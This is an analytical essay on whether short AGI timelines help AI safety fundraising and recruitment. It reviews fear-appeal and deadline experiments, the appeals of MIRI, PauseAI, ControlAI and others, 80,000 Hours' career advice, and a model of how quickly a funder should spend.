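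About 80% of the messages in the newer analysis concerned health. The effect was largest for cancer, at 0.55. For the 11 comparisons about the environment or society, it was only 0.06, which would put a typical recipient ahead of about 52% of the comparison group. A warning about AI resembles a message about the environment more than one about cancer screening, because the danger is shared, an individual can't remove it, and the person who acts gets little of the benefit. Eleven comparisons are too few to be conclusive, but they are a reason not to apply the average effect of 0.3 to AI.

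These averages also combine what people did with what they said they would do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found no difference.

*Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* reports an experiment with about 860 people in the United Kingdom that compared several ways of presenting climate change. A fictional video raised donations to environmental charities by 0.24 standard deviations compared with a control group, but didn't change support for climate policy or people's intentions to act. None of the other presentations raised donations. The result for the video is tentative because the overall difference between the groups was only marginally significant.

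### Preventing a death

A charity can describe the same donation as saving a life or as preventing a death. People tend to dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size, so Chou and Murnighan (2013), in *Life or Death Decisions*, expected talk of preventing deaths to bring in more help. They emailed 3,534 students in 19 residence groups at an American university two days before a blood drive. Some groups received only the time and place. The other emails described donating as either preventing deaths or saving lives, and the need as either urgent or moderate.

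The reported donation rate was 1.31% for students asked to prevent a death, 0.78% for those asked to save a life and 0.80% for those who got only the time and place. Chou and Murnighan report the advantage of the "prevent a death" message as statistically significant. But the rates are hard to reconcile with the turnout, because they imply about 35 donors among the students emailed, while 119 people came to the blood drive. Most of the donors may have lived elsewhere, in which case only seven or eight more students donated after the "prevent a death" email than after the "save a life" email. Everyone in a residence also got the same email, so one group of friends who decided to go together could have produced much of the difference.

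The urgency of the messages had no effect. The rate was 1.09% for urgent messages and 1.00% for moderate ones. Of these charity experiments, this one comes closest to testing a harm deadline, because the urgent emails said that two people could die every second and the moderate ones said that many could die every day. Chou and Murnighan later thought the two versions may have been too similar.

In a second study, 182 students read a flyer for a local charity that helped people find work. One version asked readers to help prevent a decline in the charity's work, and the other asked them to help increase it. Of the students who read about the possible decline, 60.2% agreed to volunteer, compared with 52.1% of those who read about the possible increase, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The task was to type addresses onto letters for a jobseeker, and fewer than one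 in five of the students who had agreed to help typed any.

But *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites an analysis of 93 studies, with 21,656 participants, in which messages about preventing disease were more persuasive when they described the benefits of acting rather than the losses from not acting. Whether emphasizing a loss helps seems to depend on the subject. It may also help to have a particular person to save. *Compassion Fade* found that people felt most for, and gave most to, a single child in need, whereas a forecast that AI could kill everyone doesn't identify any particular person.

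### Extra gifts and early gifts

If a deadline in May brings in $1,000 that donors would otherwise have sent in August, the May campaign looks like a success but doesn't raise the charity's income for the year. Researchers have to follow donors long after the deadline to tell extra gifts from early ones. The Danish charity asks for money three or four times a year, and Damgaard and Gravert followed only its spring campaign. Getting the same money earlier might still help a charity that expects AGI soon, but less than the charge assumes.

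Their experiment also shows that pressure can lead people to unsubscribe. One group with a ten-day deadline received a reminder three days before it expired. Of roughly 8,700 people in each group, 46 gave with the reminder and 30 without it. The group with the reminder gave nearly three times as much in total, although one or two large gifts may account for much of the difference. But people who got the reminder were also 75% more likely to leave the mailing list, or about 140 extra departures for 16 extra donors. In the text-message experiment, shortening the deadline roughly doubled the share who unsubscribed, from 1.5% to about 3%, without clearly increasing the number of donors.

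The charity loses money from this only if some of the people who leave would have given again. Damgaard and Gravert could not tell from one campaign how much the departures would reduce later giving. They cite other evidence that people will inconvenience themselves to avoid fundraisers, including shoppers who left a supermarket by a less convenient door. An organisation that sends an urgent appeal every few months could be losing future donors even while each campaign looks profitable.

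Urgent wording without a near date has a poor record of increasing donations. In a 2011 experiment that Knowles and colleagues review, Dean Karlan and his co-authors added "now is the time to give" to fundraising letters, and donations didn't increase. Some of the letters, sent in September, offered matching money until the end of October and others until the end of December, but the choice of deadline made no significant difference.

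A distant deadline can even discourage people. In another set of experiments that Ercolano describes, Zhu and different co-authors found that people judged a task to be harder when its deadline was further away, even though the deadline had nothing to do with the difficulty. They planned to spend more time and money on the task but were also more likely to postpone it or give up. The effect was weaker for people who had done similar work before and for tasks with clear instructions. "Help make AI safe by 2035" is a very vague task, so a donor might think it is important and still put it off.

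### From a month to five years

Some of this evidence can reasonably be applied to a warning about AGI within five years. People respond more to a danger when they also hear that a particular action will reduce it, so an appeal that explains what a donation would pay for and why it would help should do better than one that gives only a frightening date. A reminder should also prompt some people who meant to give but forgot. A charity that expects AGI in 2045 could use both methods too.

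A near date might raise or lower donations. It makes the danger more personal, since a reader who might ignore a warning about 2070 will probably expect to be alive in 2031. But frightening messages are more effective when people believe they can help, and a donor might decide it is too late. The same forecast could persuade someone who thinks a new law could pass in a year and discourage someone who thinks the necessary research will take twenty years. The more common reaction would depend on the charity's plan as well as the date it gives.

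The experiments on attention are the least applicable to AI timelines. Zhu's participants chose between deadlines of ten minutes and a day, and the longest deadline in the Danish experiment was 34 days. Five years is more than fifty times as long, and far longer than any period over which these experiments found that a shorter deadline helped. A charity can combine a long forecast with a matching offer that expires soon, but any extra money might then come from the offer rather than the forecast. The evidence that short deadlines help charities is also thin.

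AI safety donors also differ from the people in the experiments, who were mostly students or people giving a few dollars in response to an email or text. A few very large donors supply much of the money for AI safety, and they can spend months examining a proposal. If thinking about the payoff weakens the effect of a deadline, as it did in Zhu's experiment, urgency alone should affect these donors less. They might still respond strongly to a forecast because they have read the argument for it and believe it.

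Recruitment is even less like anything tested. Frightening messages did better at getting people to do something once. Giving blood takes about an hour, whereas changing career means years of training and perhaps a lower salary. Most of the students who offered to type a few addresses didn't type any, so interest shown after an alarming talk about AI is weak evidence of how many people will change jobs.

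A direct test would compare appeals that differ only in their date for AGI, and would have to follow donations and unsubscriptions for at least a year. If 0.4% of people normally gave, as in the Danish emails, the test would need roughly 20,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 0.6%. Critics can cite good evidence that fear sometimes persuades people, but existing experiments don't show whether a forecast of 2030 raises more money than one of 2045.

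## How AI safety appeals to donors use time

AI safety groups mostly leave near dates for AGI out of their appeals, although they would have reason to include them if such dates raised money. Six organisations made eight public appeals between late 2024 and 2026, and none named a year by which AGI would probably arrive or gave the odds of its arriving by a particular year. Several told donors how many months of money they had left.

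Two of the appeals came from MIRI, the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, and two from the AI Futures Project. Another, *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), came from Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how to manage a transition to superintelligent AI. The rest came from campaign groups. PauseAI US (2024) appealed in November 2024, and PauseAI Global, a separate organisation, in June 2026. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by ControlAI's leaders Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, asked for the money to win an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI).

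This is a small sample of well-known groups, and it covers only their public statements. They may talk differently to someone who could give millions.

| Appeal | When AGI will arrive | Hedges | Gift deadline | Other reasons to give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2024 | No date | Catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments step in, but no time given | None | To show whether donors support its new strategy |
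| PauseAI US, 2024 | No date | No forecast to hedge | None | Money only until the end of 2024; protests and lobbying |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | No forecast | Not "confident in AGI by 2027 or soon after" | None | Success of AI 2027; researchers it could hire |
| Forethought, 2025 | No date | Its own work is "a high variance bet" | None | Good applicants it may be unable to afford |
| MIRI, 2025 | No date | The next few years "may be" an important window | 31 December 2025 | Matching money; a bestselling book; low reserves |
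| Miotti and colleagues (ControlAI), 2026 | No date; a ban is possible "in the next few years" | About a 10% chance of success, mostly from "gut feeling" | None | Results with lawmakers that more staff could repeat |
| PauseAI Global, 2026 | No date | "A wide range of plausible timelines" | None | Money only until October 2026; low costs so far |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | "Within just a few years" | "Might" | None | Its scenarios and its plan for a slowdown |

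### MIRI in 2024 and 2025

MIRI was about as alarmed in 2024 as in 2025, but it had more money. In a late 2024 post, it told supporters that unless governments joined to suspend the most advanced AI research, "an extinction-level catastrophe is extremely likely". It also told them "We aren't in urgent need of more funds". It had planned its first fundraiser since 2019 but called it off because it had spent less than expected and the stock market had lifted its investments. It expected to end the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years.

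MIRI said donations would still be useful, mainly as a sign of what funding to expect. It didn't know whether the people who had paid for its technical research would also pay for its warnings to the public. When a reader asked why donors should choose MIRI over similar groups, a staff member replied that it was reasonable to wait for a proper appeal the following year.

An organisation that used the fear of extinction mainly to raise money would be unlikely to have told donors to wait. But an organisation with plenty of money risks little by being candid, and its candour may make people more willing to believe its next appeal.

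That appeal came a year later, when MIRI (2025) set out to raise $6 million by midnight on 31 December. MIRI expected to end 2025 with $10 million and to spend about $8 million in 2026. It likes to hold two years' worth of spending, which would be $16 million, so it was $6 million short. In its newsletter, MIRI described the same gap as having enough money for 15 months and wanting enough for 24.

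This arithmetic does not depend on when AGI arrives. MIRI said it wanted two years of reserves partly so that it could start "teams and projects with long time horizons". A group that expected superintelligence within months would be unlikely to prioritize such work.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund had promised to match the first $1.6 million in donations to MIRI dollar for dollar, but MIRI would lose any part of the grant that other donors hadn't matched by the 31 December deadline.

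MIRI came closest to giving an AGI date when it said that "the next few years may be an especially important window of opportunity". Its main argument came from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die. That could be just as true of a machine built in 2060 as of one built in 2028, so MIRI could have cut the sentence about the next few years without weakening its case.

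The appeal still gives the impression that time is short. MIRI wrote that the leading companies are "explicitly rushing to create superintelligence", and a reader who has heard those companies' forecasts will supply a date. This gives MIRI some of the benefit of a near date without making a forecast that could turn out wrong. The wording doesn't show whether MIRI was being deliberately vague or didn't know the date.

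### Where MIRI's money came from

MIRI published unusually detailed results in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

| When | From whom | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Before 25 December | Individual donors | $514,853 |
| From 25 December, except the 31st | Individual donors | $705,157 |
| 31 December | Individual donors | $582,427 |
| After the match succeeded | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1,600,000 |
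| January 2026 | One anonymous donor | $2.9 million |
| Shortly afterwards | Dustin Moskovitz | $10 million |

About 350 individual donors gave $1,802,437. Matching brought the total to $3,402,437, just under 57% of the target, but MIRI still called the fundraiser the strongest in its history.

About 71% of the money from individual donors arrived in the last week or so, and 32% on the last day. People in the Danish deadline experiment mostly gave within a few days of being asked or not at all, but many of MIRI's donors seem to have waited. The appeal, the matching offer and the American tax year all ended on 31 December, so it is hard to know which of these they were responding to. Some might have given the same amount in January had there been no deadline.

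The match probably had some effect. MIRI's first count, in January, was just over $1.6 million, barely more than it needed to earn the whole grant. Late cheques and employers' contributions raised the total to $1.8 million. MIRI reported that many donors had "rallied in the final stretch" to secure the match.

The largest gifts came after the deadline, when matching was no longer available. The anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the $6 million target. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, then gave $10 million. Together they gave about seven times as much as the 350 people who had met the deadline. The target clearly mattered to the anonymous donor, who might have given less or nothing if MIRI hadn't announced a shortfall. MIRI doesn't explain why Moskovitz gave.

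Several things besides short timelines could have affected how much MIRI raised. MIRI hadn't held a fundraiser for six years, so some supporters may have been waiting to be asked. The book had become a bestseller in September, and its authors had been on television and large podcasts. AI was constantly in the news. The matching grant doubled the value of most gifts. Cryptocurrency prices, however, had fallen for much of the autumn, and MIRI thinks this reduced donations from supporters who had made money from cryptocurrency. More than half the donors were new, and they gave 38% of the money. They could have given because of the book, the news, the match or a belief that AGI was close, and there is no way to tell from MIRI's figures.

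### Deadlines set by the bank balance

PauseAI US was closer to running out of money. It had expected a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round but received none, so it had only enough to last the few weeks until the end of 2024. It asked for $150,000 to keep going until the middle of 2025. PauseAI Global had four months of money left when it appealed, and told donors that $300,000 a year would keep it running, about $1 million would let it grow as planned, and about $3.5 million would let it expand in every area.

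Forethought's need was less urgent, since it had enough money to last until mid-December 2026. It asked for $3.9 million to expand its team and keep operating until June 2027. It wanted the money soon because it was in the middle of hiring. It expected to find more people worth employing than it could pay for, and a good applicant who gets no offer will take another job.

These are gift deadlines of a sort, and a malaria charity could use any of them. A donor can check them against the organisation's accounts.

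PauseAI Global treated short timelines partly as an obstacle to raising money. It said one of the strongest objections to its work was that nobody could build a powerful enough movement in the time available. It replied that it had already built groups in more than 15 countries on less than $600,000. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, was at least 80% confident that the organization could build a large and effective movement in under two years with ten times the resources.

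PauseAI Global's main argument for giving now doesn't depend on a particular date. The group expects a shocking event to make a pause politically possible for a short time, and argues that only a movement that already exists will be able to use the opportunity. Since nobody knows when that will happen, it says the movement should be ready early. The group also made the more alarming claim that its work was "likely decisive to humanity's survival past the next few years". Critics object to this kind of claim, which implies that the danger is only a few years away without giving odds or a source.

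ControlAI gave odds for its own success, estimating that $50 million a year would buy about a 10% chance of an international ban on superintelligence and that around $500 million would raise the chance to about 30%. It said in a footnote that these probabilities came mostly from gut feeling. The post originally appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many people in AI safety post, under the headline *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*. One reader called the headline clickbait, voted against the post and asked for evidence that the group's past forecasts had been accurate. The reader changed their vote after ControlAI changed the title. At least some readers of these appeals object to dramatic numbers with little support, which gives fundraisers who want their backing a reason to be careful.

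The AI Futures Project has the strongest temptation to raise money by predicting a date for AGI, because forecasting AGI is its job and its best-known work has a year in the title. Yet in its 2025 appeal, it told donors that it might write a new ending to AI 2027 with longer timelines, to make clear that it wasn't confident in AGI by 2027 or soon after. A hurried donor could easily have missed this, because it appeared in a list of possible projects, while 2027 was in the scenario's name. By September 2025 the group had received $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors, close to the top of the range it had asked for.

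### What donors say

One donor to PauseAI US did give because of a short timeline, donating a bitcoin then worth about $90,000. The donor wrote that stopping AI development was practically the only way to "survive the next 5-10 years" and added, "There's no point being rich when the world ends." PauseAI US hadn't mentioned that timeframe, so the donor must have got it from somewhere else.

This is probably the best evidence in any of these appeals that short timelines bring in money. It also shows why counting the dates in appeals can miss the effect of short timelines on donations. A charity doesn't need to tell its readers that AGI is near if they already believe it, and another organisation's forecast can lead people to donate to a charity whose own appeal gives no date.

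Other donors gave despite disagreeing about the date. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made what he called a token donation to the AI Futures Project in 2025. He thought the pace of AI 2027 was "substantially faster than I predict", but found the scenario "scarily plausible" and trusted the team's judgement. He was also impressed by how much public attention it had received. The early date may still have contributed to Nanda's gift, if it helped the scenario get that attention.

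Donors also give out of gratitude and personal trust. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and a conference centre in Berkeley, raised $1,458,355 of a $2 million goal through one donation website. A donor there described Lightcone's staff as "the most sincere, dedicated, and brilliant people I know". Several people who gave Lightcone thousands of dollars have said publicly that they had benefited from LessWrong for years and thought it fair to pay something back. Lightcone's head has told donors that he considers AI 2027's timelines too short, even though he claims about 30% of the credit for its impact because his team built its website.

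People who were still deciding tended to ask about the organisation. One reader of MIRI's 2025 appeal wanted a list of what MIRI had produced and spent over several years. A reader of the PauseAI US appeal asked what the group's lobbyist had done before and how his work differed from other groups' work. Another reader was "highly skeptical" that AI would cause extinction or soon improve beyond human control, and asked what the movement offered people worried about job losses and misinformation. PauseAI US answered that it welcomed anyone who wanted a pause, whatever the reason. Insisting on AGI by 2030 could have put that reader off.

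Comments like these overrepresent people who enjoy explaining their views on forums, and the largest donors rarely post there. Forethought's experience suggests that a public appeal may have little influence on those donors. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving had evaluated Forethought and was recommending it to donors, but Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and his wife do much of their giving, didn't think it fit the foundation's own preferences.

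The donors are also about to change. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the company's November 2026 IPO price. Many employees have also become rich, but they can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows which causes they will choose. A jump in AI safety donations in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that appealing to short timelines raises money.

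### A test that someone could run

If anyone has published a survey asking AI safety donors when they expect AGI and what prompted their last gift, it is hard to find. The same is true of experiments that change only the date in an appeal. The nearest study is *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), which reports a 2024 survey of 1,026 adults in Sweden. The survey asked whether and when they expected various AI developments, including machines that could do every job as well as people and superintelligence beyond human control. The study didn't examine whether these beliefs affected their giving.

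Adding a question about donations would show whether people who expect AGI sooner give more. Their expected date might still not be the cause, because people who already care about AI safety are likely to both read more forecasts and give more.

The organisations may not know which messages work. In its 2025 appeal, MIRI wrote that it needed to hire someone to measure which messages and arguments were effective. MIRI had therefore probably not been carefully adjusting its claims to maximise donations, though fundraisers can also learn from experience or copy what seems to have worked for others.

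MIRI has about 350 donors, too few for it to test the effect of a date on its own. ControlAI could come closer to such a test. Miotti and colleagues report that it has 180,000 email subscribers, about 2% of whom act when asked to contact their lawmakers. If ControlAI sent half its subscribers a message with a near date for superintelligence and the other half the same message without one, it would have a good chance of detecting a rise from 2% to about 2.2%. The test would measure contact with lawmakers rather than donations, since ControlAI isn't set up to take small donations and asks individual donors for at least $100,000.

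## How career advice and recruitment use time

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on helping people work on AGI because it thought it "plausible" that AI companies would build AGI by 2030. AI safety fundraisers mostly avoided naming a year. 80,000 Hours asks people for years of their working lives, so a date that is too early could harm them more than it harms a donor.

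### The move to AGI

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as its most pressing problem since 2016, so the announcement mainly changed how much of its work concerned AI. In the discussion under *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), staff said that about 12 of the podcast's 38 main episodes in 2024 had been about AI, and that they planned to raise the share to about 80%. They would also be more selective about the global health, animal welfare and climate change jobs they listed on the job board. Older articles would stay online, but the organisation would write almost nothing new on subjects unrelated to AGI.

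Its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, said that by AGI the staff meant a system at least as good as half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, which is a much lower bar than some definitions set. The announcement also cited the public forecasting site Metaculus, where the forecast date for AGI had moved from the late 2050s to 2030 in three years. One reader objected that an AI could meet the site's criteria without being able to replace an office worker. Bowerman agreed that the Metaculus question was a "mediocre proxy" and said he had included it to show how far forecasts had moved.

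Arden Koehler, who ran the 80,000 Hours website, hoped the change would reach older people who were "more motivated by urgency", but she thought it might well shrink the audience overall. An organiser of the effective altruism group at the University of Chicago wrote that his group would probably stop sending newcomers to 80,000 Hours for advice, since many of them hadn't yet chosen a cause. Koehler went ahead because she believed the website should tell people how urgent the staff thought AI was. This counts against the idea that 80,000 Hours chose 2030 to bring in more people, although it may have hoped to bring in more of the people it most wanted.

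### Todd's argument for switching soon

Benjamin Todd argued for changing careers quickly in two 80,000 Hours articles, *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do* and *The case for prioritising AI risks*. AI has improved quickly because companies use more computing power and more researchers every year, and Todd expects that growth to run into limits between about 2028 and 2032. He concludes that AGI is most likely to arrive before then, which makes the next five years especially important. He argues that someone who switches now could help during that period and return to their old career if AGI doesn't come.

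Arithmetic supports the claim that growth must slow. Todd estimates that the computing power used to train AI grows fourfold a year, and that chips become twice as efficient about every two years. To maintain that growth, a company would have to multiply its spending by about 2.8 each year. If it spent $100 million on training a model in 2025, it would have to spend about $18 billion in 2030 and more than $1 trillion in 2034. No company can sustain such increases for long, though exactly how long depends on what it earns.

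Todd has since given reasons to think the growth could last longer. In May 2026 he told 80,000 Hours' podcast that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years, and that a tenfold increase in computing power had recently brought AI companies about ten times the revenue, which they could spend on more chips. If AI learned to do AI research, it would also relieve the shortage of researchers. Todd thought each company could then run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million of them. He still expected computing power to become harder to expand. The limit is real, but it may come later than Todd's range of 2028 to 2032.

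It also doesn't follow that AGI will probably come before the limit. Computing power that grows fourfold a year increases 64 times in three years, and computing power that grows by 50% a year increases almost as much in ten. If AGI needs only a certain amount of computing power, a slowdown would delay it without making it much less likely. Todd's conclusion holds only if AGI is close enough for the current rapid growth to reach it, or so far away that slower growth would take decades to reach it. In 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, he calls the choice between AGI by around 2030 and a marked slowdown a simplification.

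80,000 Hours has since moved its forecast later. Its *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) referred to "AGI by 2030" until January 2026, when the organisation changed the phrase to "AGI within the next decade". It explained in a footnote that it still considered AGI by 2030 plausible but now thought 2030 to 2035 more likely, with neither period above 50%. Someone who followed Todd's argument in 2025 would have planned around a crucial period ending in about 2030, before the five years that the organisation now considers more likely.

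Even if AGI arrives by 2030, people might still be able to do useful work afterward. 80,000 Hours expects unusually good opportunities to continue for 1 to 10 years after AGI, while society is deciding how to use it. Todd also points out that fewer than 10,000 people work full-time on the risks, so each new person can make a large difference. That is a good reason to join the field, but it would apply equally if AGI were due in 2045.

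### The way back

In 80,000 Hours' article, Todd writes that if transformative AI doesn't emerge within five years, "you'll have time to return to your previous path", which makes switching seem much less risky. Elsewhere he says only that people can "probably" return. He gives no evidence of how people have fared when they tried, which must depend heavily on the career they left.

A 28-year-old software engineer who spends five years on AI safety research may come back more employable, because companies want people who understand AI. A civil servant who moves to a think tank can keep many of the same contacts. A surgeon who left for five years would get out of practice and might need supervised retraining before operating again. A historian who gives up a permanent university post may never find another, because rivals will have had five more years to publish.

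Todd suggests that people under 24 typically focus on building skills and people over 30 on using the skills they have, while those in between can do either. This makes sense if the aim is to do as much good as possible before AGI, since older people can contribute sooner. But the more urgent advice then goes to people who have more to lose by leaving their jobs, such as seniority, a pension or a salary that pays a mortgage. A 22-year-old may have no previous career to return to, but can start one at 27 without seeming very late.

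Returning to an old job doesn't recover the income lost by leaving it. A person who takes a pay cut of $30,000 a year for five years gives up $150,000, and more if they would have been promoted had they stayed. That might be acceptable to someone with savings but impossible for a parent without any. Todd says many jobs in the field pay well, and suggests that people who can't make a large change donate, spread the ideas or prepare to switch later.

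One point in the assurance's favor is that people would mostly want to return if AI had progressed slowly, in which case their old professions would probably still exist. But many others might leave AI safety at the same time, all looking for similar jobs. People would also have to decide when to leave the field. An AI safety researcher who reaches 2030 and hears that AGI will probably come by 2035 has a reason to stay another five years, but resuming a career is much harder after ten years away than after five.

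### When a year of training pays off

80,000 Hours estimates that people have 4 to 15 years in which they can make a difference, counting both the time before AGI and the time afterwards when they still can. Todd writes that over that period, spending a year to become 30% more productive or influential is "probably a good deal", so he doesn't tell everyone to start work immediately.

If a year of training raises a person's output by 30%, training first produces more total work only when the useful period is longer than about 4.33 years. Let T be the length of that period in years, and let one unit be a year of work at the person's present ability. Someone who starts immediately does T units, while someone who trains for the first year does 1.3 × (T − 1). The two are equal when 0.3T = 1.3, so T is about 4.33.

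| Useful period | Work if they start now | Work if they train for a year | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3.0 | 2.6 | 13% less |
| 4 years | 4.0 | 3.9 | 2.5% less |
| 5 years | 5.0 | 5.2 | 4% more |
| 10 years | 10.0 | 11.7 | 17% more |
| 15 years | 15.0 | 18.2 | 21% more |

Training is worth the time across all but the bottom of Todd's range. A student who expects 15 useful years should take the course, but should skip it if they become convinced that only three remain. A two-year master's degree that also made someone 30% more productive would make up for the time spent only after about 8.7 years, and a three-year course with the same benefit would take 13. A year of training that doubled someone's productivity would take two.

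The time someone has to do useful work includes any period after AGI arrives when people can still contribute. Suppose AGI is three years away and a student is deciding whether to start work now or train first. If people can do useful work for only one year after AGI arrives, the student has four years and should start now. If they can do it for five years, the student has eight and should train first. Two advisers who agree on the date of AGI can therefore give opposite advice because they disagree about how long people will remain useful afterwards.

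Nobody knows how long the period will be, and this uncertainty favours training. A student who trains loses 0.4 units of work if the period lasts three years and gains 3.2 if it lasts 15. The potential gain is eight times the potential loss, so a student who thinks these are the only two possibilities should train unless they are almost 90% sure of the shorter one.

This assumes that every year of work is equally valuable, which Todd doesn't believe. He thinks the most important moments will probably come when companies first deploy systems powerful enough to settle parts of the future permanently. If those moments are several years away, that is another reason to train first. If this year matters most, perhaps because governments are about to write the main laws, that could be a reason to skip the course. Over a ten-year period, the student should start immediately only if this year's work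 is worth more than 2.7 ordinary years.

### Three futures, and whom each one suits

By 2026, Todd was advising people to plan for more than one date. In the May podcast interview, which Qureshi (2026) summarises, he described three possible futures:

- AI companies build an automated AI researcher within a couple of years, and AGI follows by about 2028 to 2030.
- Limits on computing power and other bottlenecks delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s.
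- Present methods stop working or become too expensive, and progress stalls, possibly for several decades.

Todd told 80,000 Hours that most people shouldn't act as if they had "three years or nothing", though he took short timelines seriously. He had been shocked in February to hear forecasters he respected give a 10% chance that AI research would be automated that year, and he cited Anthropic's Jack Clark, who estimated a 60% chance by the end of 2028.

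Todd thinks younger people should usually aim for the early 2030s, while established people, who have less to gain from further preparation, can concentrate on the earliest dates. Some people argue that everyone should plan for the earliest date, because each person's work would matter most then. Todd replies that a student who has just started college may not have graduated by 2029, but might be able to do 10 or even 100 times as much after ten years of working their way up in government.

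The best year to aim for is when a person's ability to help is growing at the same percentage rate as the value of each contribution is falling. He describes it as the point where the curves for ability and value cross, but that point depends on the units used to draw them. If a student becomes 30% more capable each year while the value of a given contribution falls by 15%, it is worth aiming later. Once the student is improving by only about 15% a year, further delay no longer helps. The student should also give less weight to years when AGI is unlikely to arrive.

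A stall of several decades in AI progress would call for a more traditional career. 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful* says that most people are most productive between 40 and 50, which gives a 22-year-old about two decades to improve. Todd's earlier guide tells everyone to have a back-up plan, or to choose steps that leave them in a reasonable position if AGI takes much longer. He also advises people to spend two years excelling at something else rather than four being mediocre at a job in AI. An organisation that only wanted to fill AI jobs quickly would have little reason to give that advice.

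### A request for a way to reverse course

In a comment on *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* on 30 March 2025, a reader called untanglerfish asked 80,000 Hours to commit publicly to returning to its broader work if its timelines proved wrong. The reader proposed that the organisation leave its "emergency AGI response mode" if yearly investment in AI fell below a certain amount, or if AI failed to reach a certain benchmark by 2030, but left the numbers blank. Five days earlier, another reader had asked when the organisation would choose its warning signs, whether it would publish them and how likely it thought the change was to be a mistake.

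Neither reader had received an answer in the thread by 4 April, when Bowerman posted a long update there about the organisation's plans. 80,000 Hours had already said in the announcement that it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong. It had also said it would have a "reasonably high threshold" for changing direction.

80,000 Hours changed its main expectation for AGI from "by 2030" to "within the next decade" but kept its strategy. It had not published a condition for reconsidering that strategy, so nobody outside could tell how much later the date would have to get before it did, which is why the request for a condition was reasonable. Keeping the strategy could still be the right decision, since AGI by 2035 would also be soon compared with a 40-year career, and the organisation was open about the new wording. But its public reason for the move in 2025 had been AGI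 by 2030, and readers who changed jobs because of that date might have decided differently if they had heard 2035.

The proposed investment test would have suited Todd's argument well, because he expects AI to advance quickly only while companies can keep spending more. A sharp fall in spending would mean they had reached the limits. A benchmark would be harder to choose, since AI might pass it and still be unable to do most jobs.

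### What recruits hear, and what becomes of them

80,000 Hours tells readers that the danger is near and that they can enter the field quickly. In its article, Todd wrote that people could often find a job after about 100 hours of reading and conversations, and that someone who switched now could be "among the first 10,000 people" helping. By 2026, the organisation was promoting *How to get into AI safety in 3 months*, a guide by Matt Beard, one of its advisers. A quick route would appeal to a busy person regardless of when AGI arrives.

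In the podcast, Todd recommended two kinds of training that take different amounts of time. BlueDot's introductory courses are meant to ground people in the problems before they choose a role. Fellowships last three months, a year or sometimes two years, and aim to advance people as quickly as possible. A three-month fellowship that made someone 30% more productive would make up for the time it took within about 13 months of starting, while a two-year fellowship with the same benefit would need almost nine years. A longer fellowship would have to teach much more to suit someone who expects AGI soon.

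Todd acknowledged that many people won't get in. He told 80,000 Hours that many of the jobs are "very competitive", with a lot of applicants for each place. His articles mention more than 300 open jobs and a newsletter with over 500,000 subscribers, so if one subscriber in a hundred applied, there would be about 17 applicants for each job. He suggested that people who got no offers spend a year or two learning a useful skill in another field, or help from the job they already had.

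The firmest deadline in the interview was for ordering Todd's newly released book on choosing a career. He asked listeners to order it that week to help it onto the bestseller lists.

He illustrated his advice with Jess Whittlestone, who studied philosophy at Oxford, worked on evidence-based policy and later became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. He also recalled that 80,000 Hours had encouraged people to work on AI in 2015 or 2016, and said that those who did are now often in senior positions. Both examples show that a career change can go very well, but today's senior staff don't include the people who tried at the same time and left. Whittlestone also reached her position through several other jobs, not a three-month transition.

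Figures for everyone who switched are scarce. A biography of Todd in Super Data Science Podcast's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* credits 80,000 Hours with having "led thousands to change career path". That total covers more than a decade and includes people who went into other causes. Some of them would probably have changed careers anyway. Critics and recruits would most like to know how many people moved because they expected AGI soon, how many were still in the field several years later and how many had tried to go back, but the total doesn't include these figures.

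## How a timeline sets the rate of spending

A foundation with $1 billion can give it all away this year, or invest it and give away the income indefinitely. If money will do little good once AGI arrives, each year of saving carries a risk that AGI comes before the money is spent. That yearly risk is higher for a funder who expects AGI soon, so that funder should spend faster.

### A simple model

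The economist Frank Ramsey worked out in 1928 how quickly to draw down savings. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* applies his result to donors, in a form due to Philip Trammell, an economist who studies the timing of giving. Adding AGI to it takes four numbers:

- r is the yearly return on the fund.
- d is the ordinary discount rate, which covers every reason other than AGI to value later spending less, such as the risk of a war.
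- h is the yearly chance that AGI arrives and later spending loses its value.
- n is the strength of diminishing returns. If n is 1, doubling a year's spending halves the good that an extra dollar does. If n is 2, doubling it cuts that good to a quarter.

Under the best schedule, the funder can't do more good by moving a dollar from one year to another. A dollar saved for a year grows by r, but the good it does then counts for less, by d + h. These balance when yearly spending grows at a rate of (r − d − h)/n. A fund that earns 5% and wants its payments to grow by 2% a year can pay out 3% of its value, so the share to spend is the return minus the growth rate:

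r − (r − d − h)/n = (d + h − (1 − n)r)/n

If n is 1, this equals d + h, which does not depend on the return. A higher return makes saving more rewarding, but it also makes the fund richer, and the two effects cancel.

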